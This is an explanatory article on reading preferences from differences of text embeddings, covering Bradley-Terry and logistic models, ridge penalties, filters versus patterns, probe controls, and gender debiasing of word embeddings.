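# Reading Preferences from Differences of Text Embeddings

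## How subtracting two embeddings yields a preference vector

A preference vector is a list of numbers that summarises a set of choices between texts. An experimenter shows a person or a language model two texts at a time and records each choice. A computer turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, subtracts one embedding from the other, and fits weights that predict the choice from the difference. Each position in the embedding has one weight, so the weights define a direction in the same space as the texts. Researchers can then check what kind of text lies further along that direction, such as longer answers, politer ones, or happier scenarios.

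A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. An embedding model is a neural network that reads a text of any length and returns a fixed number of coordinates, often several hundred to a few thousand. It is trained to give related texts similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two lentil soup recipes are close together, and that of a tenancy agreement is far from both. Below, e(x) is the embedding of text x. The choices determine only the weights, and the embedding model stays frozen.

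### From comparisons to scores

The statistics of paired comparison long predate language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. People judge these inconsistently from one occasion to the next, so Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces a fluctuating impression in the observer, and that specimen A looks better than specimen B whenever the difference between the two impressions, a − b, is positive. One can then estimate the distance between A and B on a scale from the proportion of occasions on which A wins. Thurstone also remarked that an observer in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens. This would raise marks out of ten, but it need not change the difference between the two impressions.

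Preference vectors usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 for rating chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to it. One of them, from 1955, assumes only that odds multiply across any three texts, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then A beats C at odds of 6 to 1.

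That is enough to force a score on every text. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so log-odds now add up along a chain. Pick any text R as a reference and define u(x) as the log-odds that x beats R. Going from A to B by way of R gives

log-odds(A beats B) = u(A) − u(B).

The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts log-odds back into a probability, so P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Thurstone's version replaces the Bradley-Terry model's sigmoid with a cumulative normal curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fits are usually very similar. The assumption about odds rules out preferences that run in a circle.

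What a score means depends on where the randomness comes from. In Thurstone's basic case, it comes from one observer whose judgements vary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes an interpretation that suits data from many annotators, in which each annotator is perfectly consistent but has private biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The score then describes a population and may not match the preference of any individual in it. Thurstone had seen this difficulty, and trusted group judgements only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

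### From scores to embedding differences

The classical form of the model gives each item a separate score. This works well when there are few items and many comparisons of each. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, with the average model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons. In preference data for texts, however, each text typically appears in only one comparison, so N texts come with about N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate N scores. These scores also can't be used to predict preferences for new texts.

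The remedy dates from 1973, when the statistician A. Springall made the score a weighted sum of measured characteristics. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual of a statistical software package, has an example with fighting lizards. In place of a free-standing ability for each animal, the model predicts ability from body length. The estimated weight is 0.205, so each extra unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.23. (The evidence for even this one weight is thin, and lizards of equal length still differ a good deal in ability.) For texts, Sun and colleagues suggest sentence embeddings as the measured characteristics. The score becomes

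u(x) = w·e(x),

where the dot product w·e(x) multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by its weight and adds up the results. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the weights come out as a common factor:

P(A beats B) = σ(w·e(A) − w·e(B)) = σ(w·(e(A) − e(B))).

The right-hand side is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome by setting its log-odds equal to a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs here are the coordinates of the embedding difference, and any statistics package can fit the weights. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) arrive at the same expression in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, which deals with fake user profiles, and call their model "Bayesian logistic regression on embedding differences".

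The classical model is a special case. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes it by representing each item as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the item's own place, then subtracting those lists. An embedding describes the text instead of only identifying it, so texts with similar embeddings get similar scores.

Subtracting the embeddings before weighting them works only because the score is linear. With a nonlinear score function, one has to compute both scores first and then subtract them. In *OR Else* (2026), for example, a small network of about a million parameters turns a frozen language model's representation into a score, and that network has no single vector w to inspect.

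Economists arrived at the same formula by studying consumer choice. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) treats a traveller's choice between car, bus and train. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. Utility depends on known characteristics such as travel time and cost, and with only two alternatives the model is a logistic regression on the differences in those characteristics. McFadden tested the approach on BART, the San Francisco rail system then under construction. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access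 Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A model can predict choices very well and still misdescribe what drives them, so its fitted weights need to be interpreted with caution.

The most widely used method derived from this one is the reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how one is usually built. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that outputs words, and attach a linear layer that maps the final internal state h to a single number, W·h + b. They then train on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. W is thus a preference vector for h, but training normally changes the representation too, so h and W adapt to each other. With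 frozen embeddings, w can only use distinctions that the embedding model already draws.

### What the subtraction removes

Anything that adds the same vector to both embeddings cancels when they are subtracted. Suppose the embeddings of two answers to the same cooking question are t + a and t + b, where t represents the shared topic and a and b are specific to each answer. Their difference is (t + a) − (t + b) = a − b, so the topic doesn't affect the fit. Real embedding models aren't exactly additive. Formality, for example, may shift a recipe's embedding differently from a contract's, so some trace of the topic usually survives the subtraction.

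If both texts in every pair share a topic, subtraction cancels it, and the choices contain no evidence on whether people prefer reading about soup or about tenancy law. Yet w·e(x) still returns a score for a text on either topic, and the data don't support comparing those scores. Sun and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't require pairs to share a prompt. Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing evidence.

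The same cancellation limits what else the preference model can include. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets preferences between language models depend on prompt length. If all the language models shared one weight on prompt length, it would cancel out of every comparison, so the paper gives each language model its own weight. The estimated ranking then changed as prompts got longer.

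Scores are also relative. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. The lizard manual shows this with citations among statistics journals. When *Biometrika* is fixed at zero, the journal JASA scores −0.48 and JRSS-B scores 0.27. Fixing JASA at zero instead raises *Biometrika* to 0.48 and JRSS-B to 0.75, but the gap between JRSS-B and JASA is still 0.75. A text's score of 1.3 can therefore be judged good or bad only against the scores of other texts, and a score of zero does not mean indifference.

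If A beats B with probability 73%, B must beat A with probability 27%. The formula guarantees this symmetry because swapping the texts reverses the sign of the difference and σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Adding an intercept, the constant that logistic regression normally includes in the weighted sum, would break this symmetry. With an intercept of 0.3, the formula would give each of two equally good texts a 57% chance of beating the other.

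That result makes sense only if the constant reflects an effect of position. In baseball data from the same manual, the home side has an advantage of 0.302 in log-odds, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.35. The manual recommends the same term when presentation order might sway a judge. So an analyst should include an intercept only if they suspect that judges favour whichever text they read first, and should then code every difference as first text minus second.

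If every row of the data is winner minus loser, every label is 1. A regression with an intercept can then fit the data by raising the intercept without limit, and some software rejects data with only one label. Leaving out the intercept solves the first problem. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, solve both by entering each pair twice, once as winner minus loser with label 1 and once as loser minus winner with label 0. The second row adds no information, since the model gives both rows the same probability of being right, but it doubles the weight of the data relative to any penalty and makes naive standard errors too small. Both rows must also go into the same set, training or test, or the test set will contain comparisons already used to fit the model.

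The regression could instead take both embeddings, joined end to end, without subtracting them. With 1,000 coordinates per text, this takes 2,000 weights, one set for the first text and another for the second. Nothing ties the two sets together, so the fitted model can rate the same text by different standards depending on its position. Entering each pair in both orders prevents this, but with a ridge penalty (which discourages large weights), the best fit then has an intercept of zero and a second set of weights that is exactly the negative of the first, which makes it the same as the difference model but twice the work to fit.

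### Why the weights form a direction

Moving a text's embedding by a small step δ changes its score by w·δ. For a given step length, this change is largest when δ points the same way as w, so w is the direction in which predicted preference rises fastest. A step at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

The fit itself gives a more concrete reason for the name. Write z_i for the embedding of the winner minus that of the loser in pair i, and p_i = σ(w·z_i) for the probability that the model assigns to the choice actually made. The fit looks for the w that minimises

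−Σ log p_i + (λ/2)|w|².

The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the observed choices. The last term is the ridge penalty, where λ sets its strength and |w| is the length of w. A term like this is nearly unavoidable here because, with 1,000 coordinates and 500 pairs, some w almost always gets every pair right. Lengthening that w keeps improving the fit, so without a penalty the estimate grows without limit. The lizard data show the same problem on a small scale. One animal, whose ability the model had to estimate directly, gets an ability of 36.7 with a standard error of nearly 39 million. Swarup and colleagues get the effect of a penalty by using a prior in which the weights follow a bell curve around zero.

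At the minimum the slope of this expression is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so pair i contributes −(1 − p_i)z_i to the slope and the penalty contributes λw. Setting the total to zero gives

λw = Σ (1 − p_i) z_i.

The preference vector w is a weighted sum of the winner-minus-loser embedding differences in the data. If winners tend to be politer than losers, w includes the change that politeness makes to an embedding, along with the effects of other traits that tend to accompany politeness. It has no component along a direction in which no pair differs.

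The factor 1 − p_i determines how much each pair counts. It is 0.05 for a pair that the model gets right with a score gap of 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.95 when the loser outscores the winner by 3. The factor grows as the prediction gets worse, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores. Surprising choices therefore shape the vector more than obvious ones, and so do careless clicks and recording errors, which the formula weights in the same way.

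The probabilities depend on w, so a computer has to solve the equation by successive approximation. The exception is a very strong penalty, which keeps w close to zero. Every p_i is then close to one half, all pairs count equally, and the preference vector points along the mean difference μ, the average of winner minus loser. Under a weaker penalty, hard pairs count more than easy ones and shift the vector's direction away from μ.

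The length of w is less informative than its direction, because inconsistent choices and a stronger penalty both shorten the vector even when the underlying preference is the same.

### Reading a vector whose coordinates have no names

Each of McFadden's weights applied to a named attribute, such as travel time or cost. The coordinates of a text embedding have no such names, so a large weight on coordinate 412 can't be interpreted on its own. If we rotate the whole embedding space, so that every coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones, and rotate w with it, all dot products and predictions stay the same. The penalty also stays the same, because rotation preserves length. We therefore can't use the data to choose between sets of axes, and individual weights depend partly on the axes the embedding model happened to end up with. Sinha and colleagues add that language models pack more features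 into their internal representations than there are coordinates, so a single coordinate takes part in many features.

Rotating the embedding space doesn't change a text's score, and all four common ways of reading the vector use that score. The simplest is to score a large collection of texts, including texts that nobody ever compared, and read the ones with the highest and lowest scores. This method is appealing because it requires no hypothesis in advance, but that is also a weakness, since a reader who looks at twenty high-scoring texts will nearly always find a theme in them.

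A more disciplined check is to write the same message formally and informally, subtract the informal embedding from the formal one, and take the dot product of the difference with w. Because the score is linear, the result is the model's predicted log-odds that the formal version would be preferred to the informal one. Dividing the result by the lengths of w and the difference vector gives their cosine similarity, which measures alignment on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing a message's tone tends to change its length and vocabulary too, so it is better to average over many pairs than to rely on one.

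One can also measure named features of each text directly (word count, number of questions, presence of an apology) and regress the scores on them. The regression gives a weight for each feature and the share of the variation in scores that the features together explain. If that share is 30%, most of the vector is still undescribed. When features are correlated, the weights need careful interpretation because their signs can be misleading.

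The last approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few directions d_j from a long learned list, each with a strength a_j(x). Sinha and colleagues apply the technique to the internal states of language models, using a list of 4,096 directions with 64 active at a time. The score then splits, up to a constant and some reconstruction error, into a sum of terms a_j(x)(w·d_j), so each direction, or feature, has its own preference weight w·d_j. These features are often easier to recognise than raw coordinates, but someone still has to name them by reading the texts in which they are active and deciding what those texts have in common.

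## A worked example with two features: what the weights show and hide

With hundreds of unnamed coordinates, it is hard to see what a fit has done. Suppose instead that there are only two, politeness and length, so that each embedding difference z records how much politer and how much longer the winner was than the loser. Polite replies tend to be long, since greetings and thanks take up words. Two summaries of the data are then enough to work out the weights by hand. One is the mean difference μ. The other is the second-moment matrix Σ, which holds the average square of each coordinate and the average of their product:

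Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The ones in Σ set the units so that a typical difference on either feature has size one. The 0.8 means that a text one unit politer than the other text in its pair is on average 0.8 units longer. Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of both coordinates of the difference but leaves Σ unchanged. Σ therefore describes the pairs people were shown, and all the information about which texts they chose is in μ.

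### Solving for the weights

The fit looks for the w that maximises

E[log σ(w·z)] − λ|w|²,

where E is the average over pairs. (This is the earlier objective with its sign reversed, an average in place of the sum and λ in place of λ/2, so λ is on a different scale.) For a small score gap t, log σ(t) is close to −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. Even at a gap of 1 the error is only 0.005. Putting t = w·z and averaging turns the objective into

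−log 2 + (w·μ)/2 − (w·Σw)/8 − λ|w|².

At the maximum the slope is zero, so μ/2 − Σw/4 − 2λw = 0, which rearranges to

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without a penalty, inverting Σ gives

politeness weight = 2(μ₁ − 0.8μ₂)/0.36

length weight = 2(μ₂ − 0.8μ₁)/0.36.

Each weight depends on how far the winners' lead on that feature exceeds 0.8 times their lead on the other.

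### Longer winners, but no reward for length

Suppose winners are on average 0.2 units more polite and 0.16 units longer, so μ = (0.2, 0.16). The formula gives w = (0.4, 0). Length gets no weight, even though winners are longer, because a politeness lead of 0.2 already comes with a length lead of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. People who chose on politeness alone would produce these data.

If the length lead shrinks to 0.10, winners are still longer than losers on average, but w ≈ (0.67, −0.33), so length now counts against a text. Given their lead in politeness, we would expect winners to be 0.16 longer. They were only 0.10 longer, so among equally polite texts the shorter one must have won more often. If two replies are equally polite and one is a unit longer, the model gives the longer one a 42% chance of winning.

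Suppose winners and losers are equally long on average, so μ = (0.2, 0). Then w ≈ (1.11, −0.89), and length has a large weight even though it doesn't differ between winners and losers. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it uses age to correct for the baseline, and age gets a weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) solved the general two-feature case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. When both features vary equally, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is minus their correlation, here −0.8, so any nonzero correlation gives the suppressor a weight.

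### What the penalty does to the direction

Section 1 noted that a penalty shortens w and that a very strong one turns it towards μ. With μ = (0.2, 0.10), the formula gives:

| 8λ | Politeness weight | Length weight | Length ÷ politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.44 |

The choices are the same in every row, but the weight on length changes from negative to slightly positive. As the penalty grows, the ratio of the weights approaches 0.5, the ratio of the two components of μ. As the penalty shrinks, w approaches the mean difference corrected for correlation.

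One text in a pair is often both politer and longer than the other, but seldom politer and shorter. The mean square difference is 1.8 along the first direction and 0.2 along the second. The unpenalised fit divides the component of μ along each direction by that direction's number, which magnifies the rare contrast nine times as much as the common one. Setting 8λ = 1 adds 1 to both divisors, making them 2.8 and 1.2. The penalty therefore mostly reduces the influence of the rare contrasts, where the data are least informative, but these were the only evidence that people dislike length for its own sake.

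In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use a formula of the same form to build a family of directions inside language models and compare detecting a concept with inducing it. Their measurements show why a penalty should be judged relative to the variance of the data. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a penalty of 1 would dominate in the first model and be negligible in the second. They therefore express the penalty as a multiple of the average variance. On their scale, 8λ = 1 is a multiple of one. Anyone who reports the sign of a weight should also report the penalty, and preferably check whether the sign stays the same when the penalty changes.

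### Filters and patterns

Whether people in the second example like length is ambiguous. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) draws a distinction, in the context of brain recordings, that resolves the ambiguity. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's even though it picks up none of the brain signal, so a surgeon who took large weights to mark the signal's location could cut in the wrong place.

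Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because its job is to extract the signal and cancel everything else. To find where the signal shows up, they multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data and call the result a pattern. If every pair enters the data in both orders, the average difference is zero and the covariance matrix is simply Σ, so the pattern is Σw, up to a scale factor. For the two unpenalised fits:

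| Mean difference μ | Filter w | Pattern Σw |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.16) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.32) |
| (0.2, 0.10) | (0.67, −0.33) | (0.4, 0.2) |

In the second row, a text one unit longer than the other and equally polite scores 0.33 lower, which is the filter's entry for length. But a text one unit longer is usually about 0.8 units politer as well, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.2 higher, which is the pattern's entry. The two entries have opposite signs, but both are correct for the same people. The filter shows what helps to predict the choice once the other features are known, and the pattern shows what tends to accompany a preferred text.

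Without a penalty, Σw = 2μ, so both patterns in the table are exactly 2μ, and averaging winner minus loser is enough to get the pattern without fitting a regression. With a penalty, the pattern no longer equals 2μ. At 8λ = 1 it is (0.21, 0.18), which makes length look almost as important as politeness, although the winners' lead in length is only half their lead in politeness. This happens because the pattern describes how the features vary with the model's score, and the penalty has moved that score away from the one people follow. Haufe and colleagues likewise find that the equality is exact for least squares but fails under a penalty. After a penalised fit, it is safer to report μ than the pattern.

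Filters and patterns can differ widely. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal, and correlated each method's weights with the true locations. The correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for patterns, 0.44 for filters without a penalty, and 0.76 for filters with a ridge penalty. The penalty helped, but the filter's weights still did not accurately show where the signal was. All the filters also put large weights on one corner of the grid where there was no signal, consistently enough to pass a significance test.

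The distinction also matters for the methods of reading a preference vector described in section 1. Reading the top-scoring texts in a large collection shows the pattern, so if whole texts vary as the differences do, those texts will be polite and long. Lengthening a message while keeping its tone fixed, then taking the dot product of the change with w, shows the filter and gives a negative number. An analyst who tries both methods may think one of them has failed.

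Neither vector shows what causes people's choices, because both are calculated from Σ and μ, and different mechanisms can produce the same Σ and μ. People may reward politeness itself, or they may reward careful advice, which neither coordinate measures, and careful writers happen to be polite. In the second case, politeness would get a positive weight even though adding "please" to a careless answer would not make people more likely to choose it. Wilming and colleagues distinguish a suppressor, which has no association with the outcome, from a confounder, which influences both the outcome and another feature, and note that methods for explaining models don't tell the two apart. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains which causal conclusions a model supports, depending on its type and the design of the experiment. For texts, the direct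 test is to edit one feature, keep the rest as fixed as possible, and ask people to choose again.

### Too few pairs

So far we have assumed that Σ and μ are known exactly. With real data, we have to estimate them, and with many coordinates the fit can succeed even when there is no preference to find. In Section 1's example of 500 pairs and 1,000 coordinates, some w almost always gets every pair right. Any w with w·z = 1 for every pair does so, and finding one means solving 500 equations in 1,000 unknowns. These equations would be just as likely to have a solution if coin flips had picked the winners.

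This freedom shrinks as pairs are added. Barring chance alignments, a w with two coordinates can fit all four possible outcomes of two pairs, 8 of the 16 outcomes of four pairs, and only 20 of the 1,024 outcomes of ten pairs. A w with 1,000 coordinates can fit every outcome of up to 1,000 pairs and half of all outcomes of 2,000 pairs. With that many coordinates and up to 2,000 pairs, accuracy on the pairs used for fitting is therefore almost worthless.

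Accuracy on held-out pairs is much better evidence, since random choices can't be predicted with better than 50% accuracy. But it is weaker evidence about the direction of w, because vectors with different directions can have similar accuracy. Suppose people's choices follow w = (0.67, −0.33) and the differences are normally distributed. The true vector then predicts about 59% of choices, and the mean difference, which gives length a positive weight, predicts about 57%. A test set of 500 pairs is too small to reliably tell the two apart.

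Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the internal representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the representation. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on the weights could all raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy, did not do so reliably.

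The control works because words recur between training and test data. An equivalent for preferences would give each text a fixed random score and label the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. If the same texts appear in both training and test pairs, the fit may predict these random labels with accuracy well above 50%. Splitting the data by text instead of by pair fixes this. If every text appears only once, accuracy on the control should be near 50%.

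Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in the control task, so a probe can do the task by memorisation alone and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity isn't a property of the probe alone. The control is still useful as a baseline for a particular embedding and dataset.

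To test how stable the direction of w is, one can draw a new set of pairs from the data with replacement, refit w, and repeat this a few hundred times. In the two-feature example, the standard error of either weight is roughly 3.3 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the length weight is −0.33 with a standard error of 0.33, and about one sample in six would give it the wrong sign. With 400 pairs, about 2% of samples would. The error is partly due to the correlation between politeness and length. If they were unrelated, the standard error at 100 pairs would be 0.20.

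*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also finds that directions fitted to distinguish examples of a concept, such as striped images, from other inputs vary less as the number of examples grows. However, a summary score that counts only signs could remain noisy.

But a weight can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. With 10,000 pairs and 8λ held at 1, nearly every resample would give length a small positive weight, even though the people in this example penalize length.

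### When winning lowers a text's score

Adding the comparison "a beats b" to the data can lower a's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two coordinates. Let the coordinates be politeness and length, with e(a) = (0, 1) and e(b) = (0, 2), so that b differs from a only in being longer. Before any comparisons, w and all scores are zero. When a beats b, the model can only learn that length is bad. For a single pair and the penalty (λ/2)|w|², the equation at the minimum in section 1 is λw = (1 − p)z. With λ = 1 and z = (0, −1), its solution is w ≈ (0, −0.40). The score of b drops to −0.80, and that of a drops to −0.40. A third text c with e(c) = (1, 0) stays at zero, so a has also fallen relative to c, and the change is more than a shift in the zero point.

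The gap between the two scores, however, always rises. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of models when the new comparison has a very small weight, and for a comparison of full weight when the score is linear and the fit has a ridge penalty. Adding a pair with difference z = e(a) − e(b) moves w in the direction H⁻¹z, where the matrix H describes how sharply the objective curves. The gap changes in proportion to z·H⁻¹z, which is positive because the objective curves upwards in every direction. The score of a changes in proportion to e(a)·H⁻¹z, which can be positive or negative.

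Fageot and colleagues show that, with only two texts, a win never lowers the winner's score if and only if the embeddings are identical or their dot product is no greater than the squared length of either one. In the example, the dot product is 2 and the squared length of e(a) is 1, so the condition fails. Embeddings scaled to a common length, as many are, always satisfy it. With more texts, however, equal lengths are not enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, five texts have embeddings of equal length, but a win can still lower the winner's score when the data already contain certain other comparisons.

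The paper does identify a class of embeddings for which this can't happen, however many texts there are. When any positive number is added to the diagonal of the table of dot products between all the texts, the inverse of the result must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. Embeddings that only label non-overlapping categories meet this condition, such as a video embedding that records only which YouTube channel the video belongs to. Randomly generated embeddings usually fail it once texts greatly outnumber coordinates, as they usually do in a large collection. In simulations, the guarantee held noticeably more often when every text had an extra coordinate of its own, but what the model learns in that coordinate applies only to that text and can't help score a new one.

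## Gender and nationality: directions taken from pairs of words

Subtracting the embeddings of single words became a popular way to read meaning in 2013. A neural network learned a list of numbers for each word, its embedding, while learning to predict words from their neighbours, so words that appear near similar words ended up with similar embeddings. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the difference between two of these embeddings could represent the relation between the words. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result very close to the embedding of "queen". With this method, a researcher picks pairs of words that differ in a known way, rather than asking someone to choose between texts, and hopes that the subtraction cancels everything else.

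### Analogy tests and the answers they exclude

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a test of 19,544 analogy questions about capitals, currencies, plurals, verb tenses and other relations. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", a program uses the words' embeddings to compute biggest − big + small, then finds the word whose embedding is closest to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Only the exact expected word counts as correct.

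Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested analogies without excluding the three question words from the possible answers. The closest word was then the third word of the question (here "small") in 93% of cases, and the second ("biggest") in another 5%. Related words already have similar embeddings, so the offset biggest − big is short, and adding it to "small" gives a point still close to "small". When the question words are excluded, the nearest remaining word may be the right answer only because it is a neighbour of "small".

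To see how often this happens, Linzen ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word, which got 70% of the plurals right. Even moving in the opposite direction from the offset got 45% of them right. Over all categories, however, the full method scored about 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the offset does carry information, though how much depends on the relation. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, similarly found that offsets match people's judgements better for some relations than for others.

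Excluding the question words from the possible answers matters most for the analogies that made embeddings notorious. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) reran the standard test on embeddings trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when they allowed the question words as answers. With the usual exclusion, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gives "homemaker", and "he is to doctor as she is to" gives "nurse". Without it, they give the unbiased answers "computer programmer" and "doctor", which the standard code can't return because both appear in the questions.

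Nissim and colleagues also looked at how people select analogies to report. The first version of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed its queries, so it printed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of bias against black people, when the embeddings had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". In a later version, one of the reported words ranked, on average, 7,172nd in the list of answers, and someone who searches that far down a list can find words to fit almost any theme.

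### Removing the gender direction

The analogies exaggerated the bias, but there was other evidence for it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) placed occupations along the difference she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. This measurement excludes no answers, so the objection to analogies doesn't apply to it. Nissim and colleagues also agree that embeddings contain human biases.

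A single pair of words gives a noisy measure of gender. "Man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten differences, including she − he, daughter − son and Mary − John, and computed their top principal component, the direction along which they vary most. This component, which they call the gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences.

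They then removed g from every word that ought to be neutral. Each such embedding e became

e − (e·g)g,

rescaled to length one. A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differed only along g, which puts "babysit" at the same distance from both. Before the change, most raters judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped. Afterwards it was 6%, and the embeddings did as well as before on a standard analogy benchmark.

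In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether debiasing had removed the gender association. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original embeddings, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a clustering algorithm, which groups vectors by closeness without using labels, to divide the debiased embeddings of these 1,000 words into two groups. The groups separated the originally male words from the originally female ones with 92.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.9% with the original embeddings and 85.6% with a second debiasing method, which concentrates gender in one coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate.

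A classifier that Gonen and Goldberg trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words did about as well. When tested on 4,000 others, it recovered the original gender association of 88.9% of them after the first debiasing method and 96.5% after the second. These tests use the most gendered words, for which recovery is easiest, but the result for a general list of professions was similar. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-associated words among its neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 under the first method.

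One reason is that g is a small part of most embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between g and 327 occupation words. If two occupation words each have a component of 0.08 along g, removing g lowers their dot product by only 0.08² = 0.0064. After this removal, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

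The other reason is that the remaining traits can correlate with gender. Suppose we delete a gender coordinate but keep other traits, such as associations with clothing or sport, that each have a correlation of 0.3 with it and are otherwise independent of one another. If everything is normally distributed, one such trait lets us guess the sign of the deleted coordinate correctly 60% of the time, ten together give 75%, and a hundred give 90%.

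A direction can measure a concept well without containing all of it, as Gonen and Goldberg also say. The same is true of preference vectors. If we remove w from a set of embeddings and refit, the new vector may still predict many of the choices, using traits correlated with the ones we removed.

### From word lists to a Bradley-Terry probe

Gender has natural pairs of words, but "pleasant" and "unpleasant" need lists of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the word embedding association test (WEAT), modeled on a psychological test of people's automatic associations. It takes two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. It checks whether the target sets differ in their average cosine similarity to the attribute sets,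 and compares the result with those from random regroupings of the target words.

WEAT is closer to a preference vector than it looks. If all embeddings have length one, a word's average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant words is

e(x)·(mean pleasant embedding − mean unpleasant embedding).

The vector in brackets is the mean difference μ over all pleasant–unpleasant pairs. WEAT therefore scores words along the same direction as a Bradley-Terry fit with a very strong penalty. Neither corrects for correlations between coordinates.

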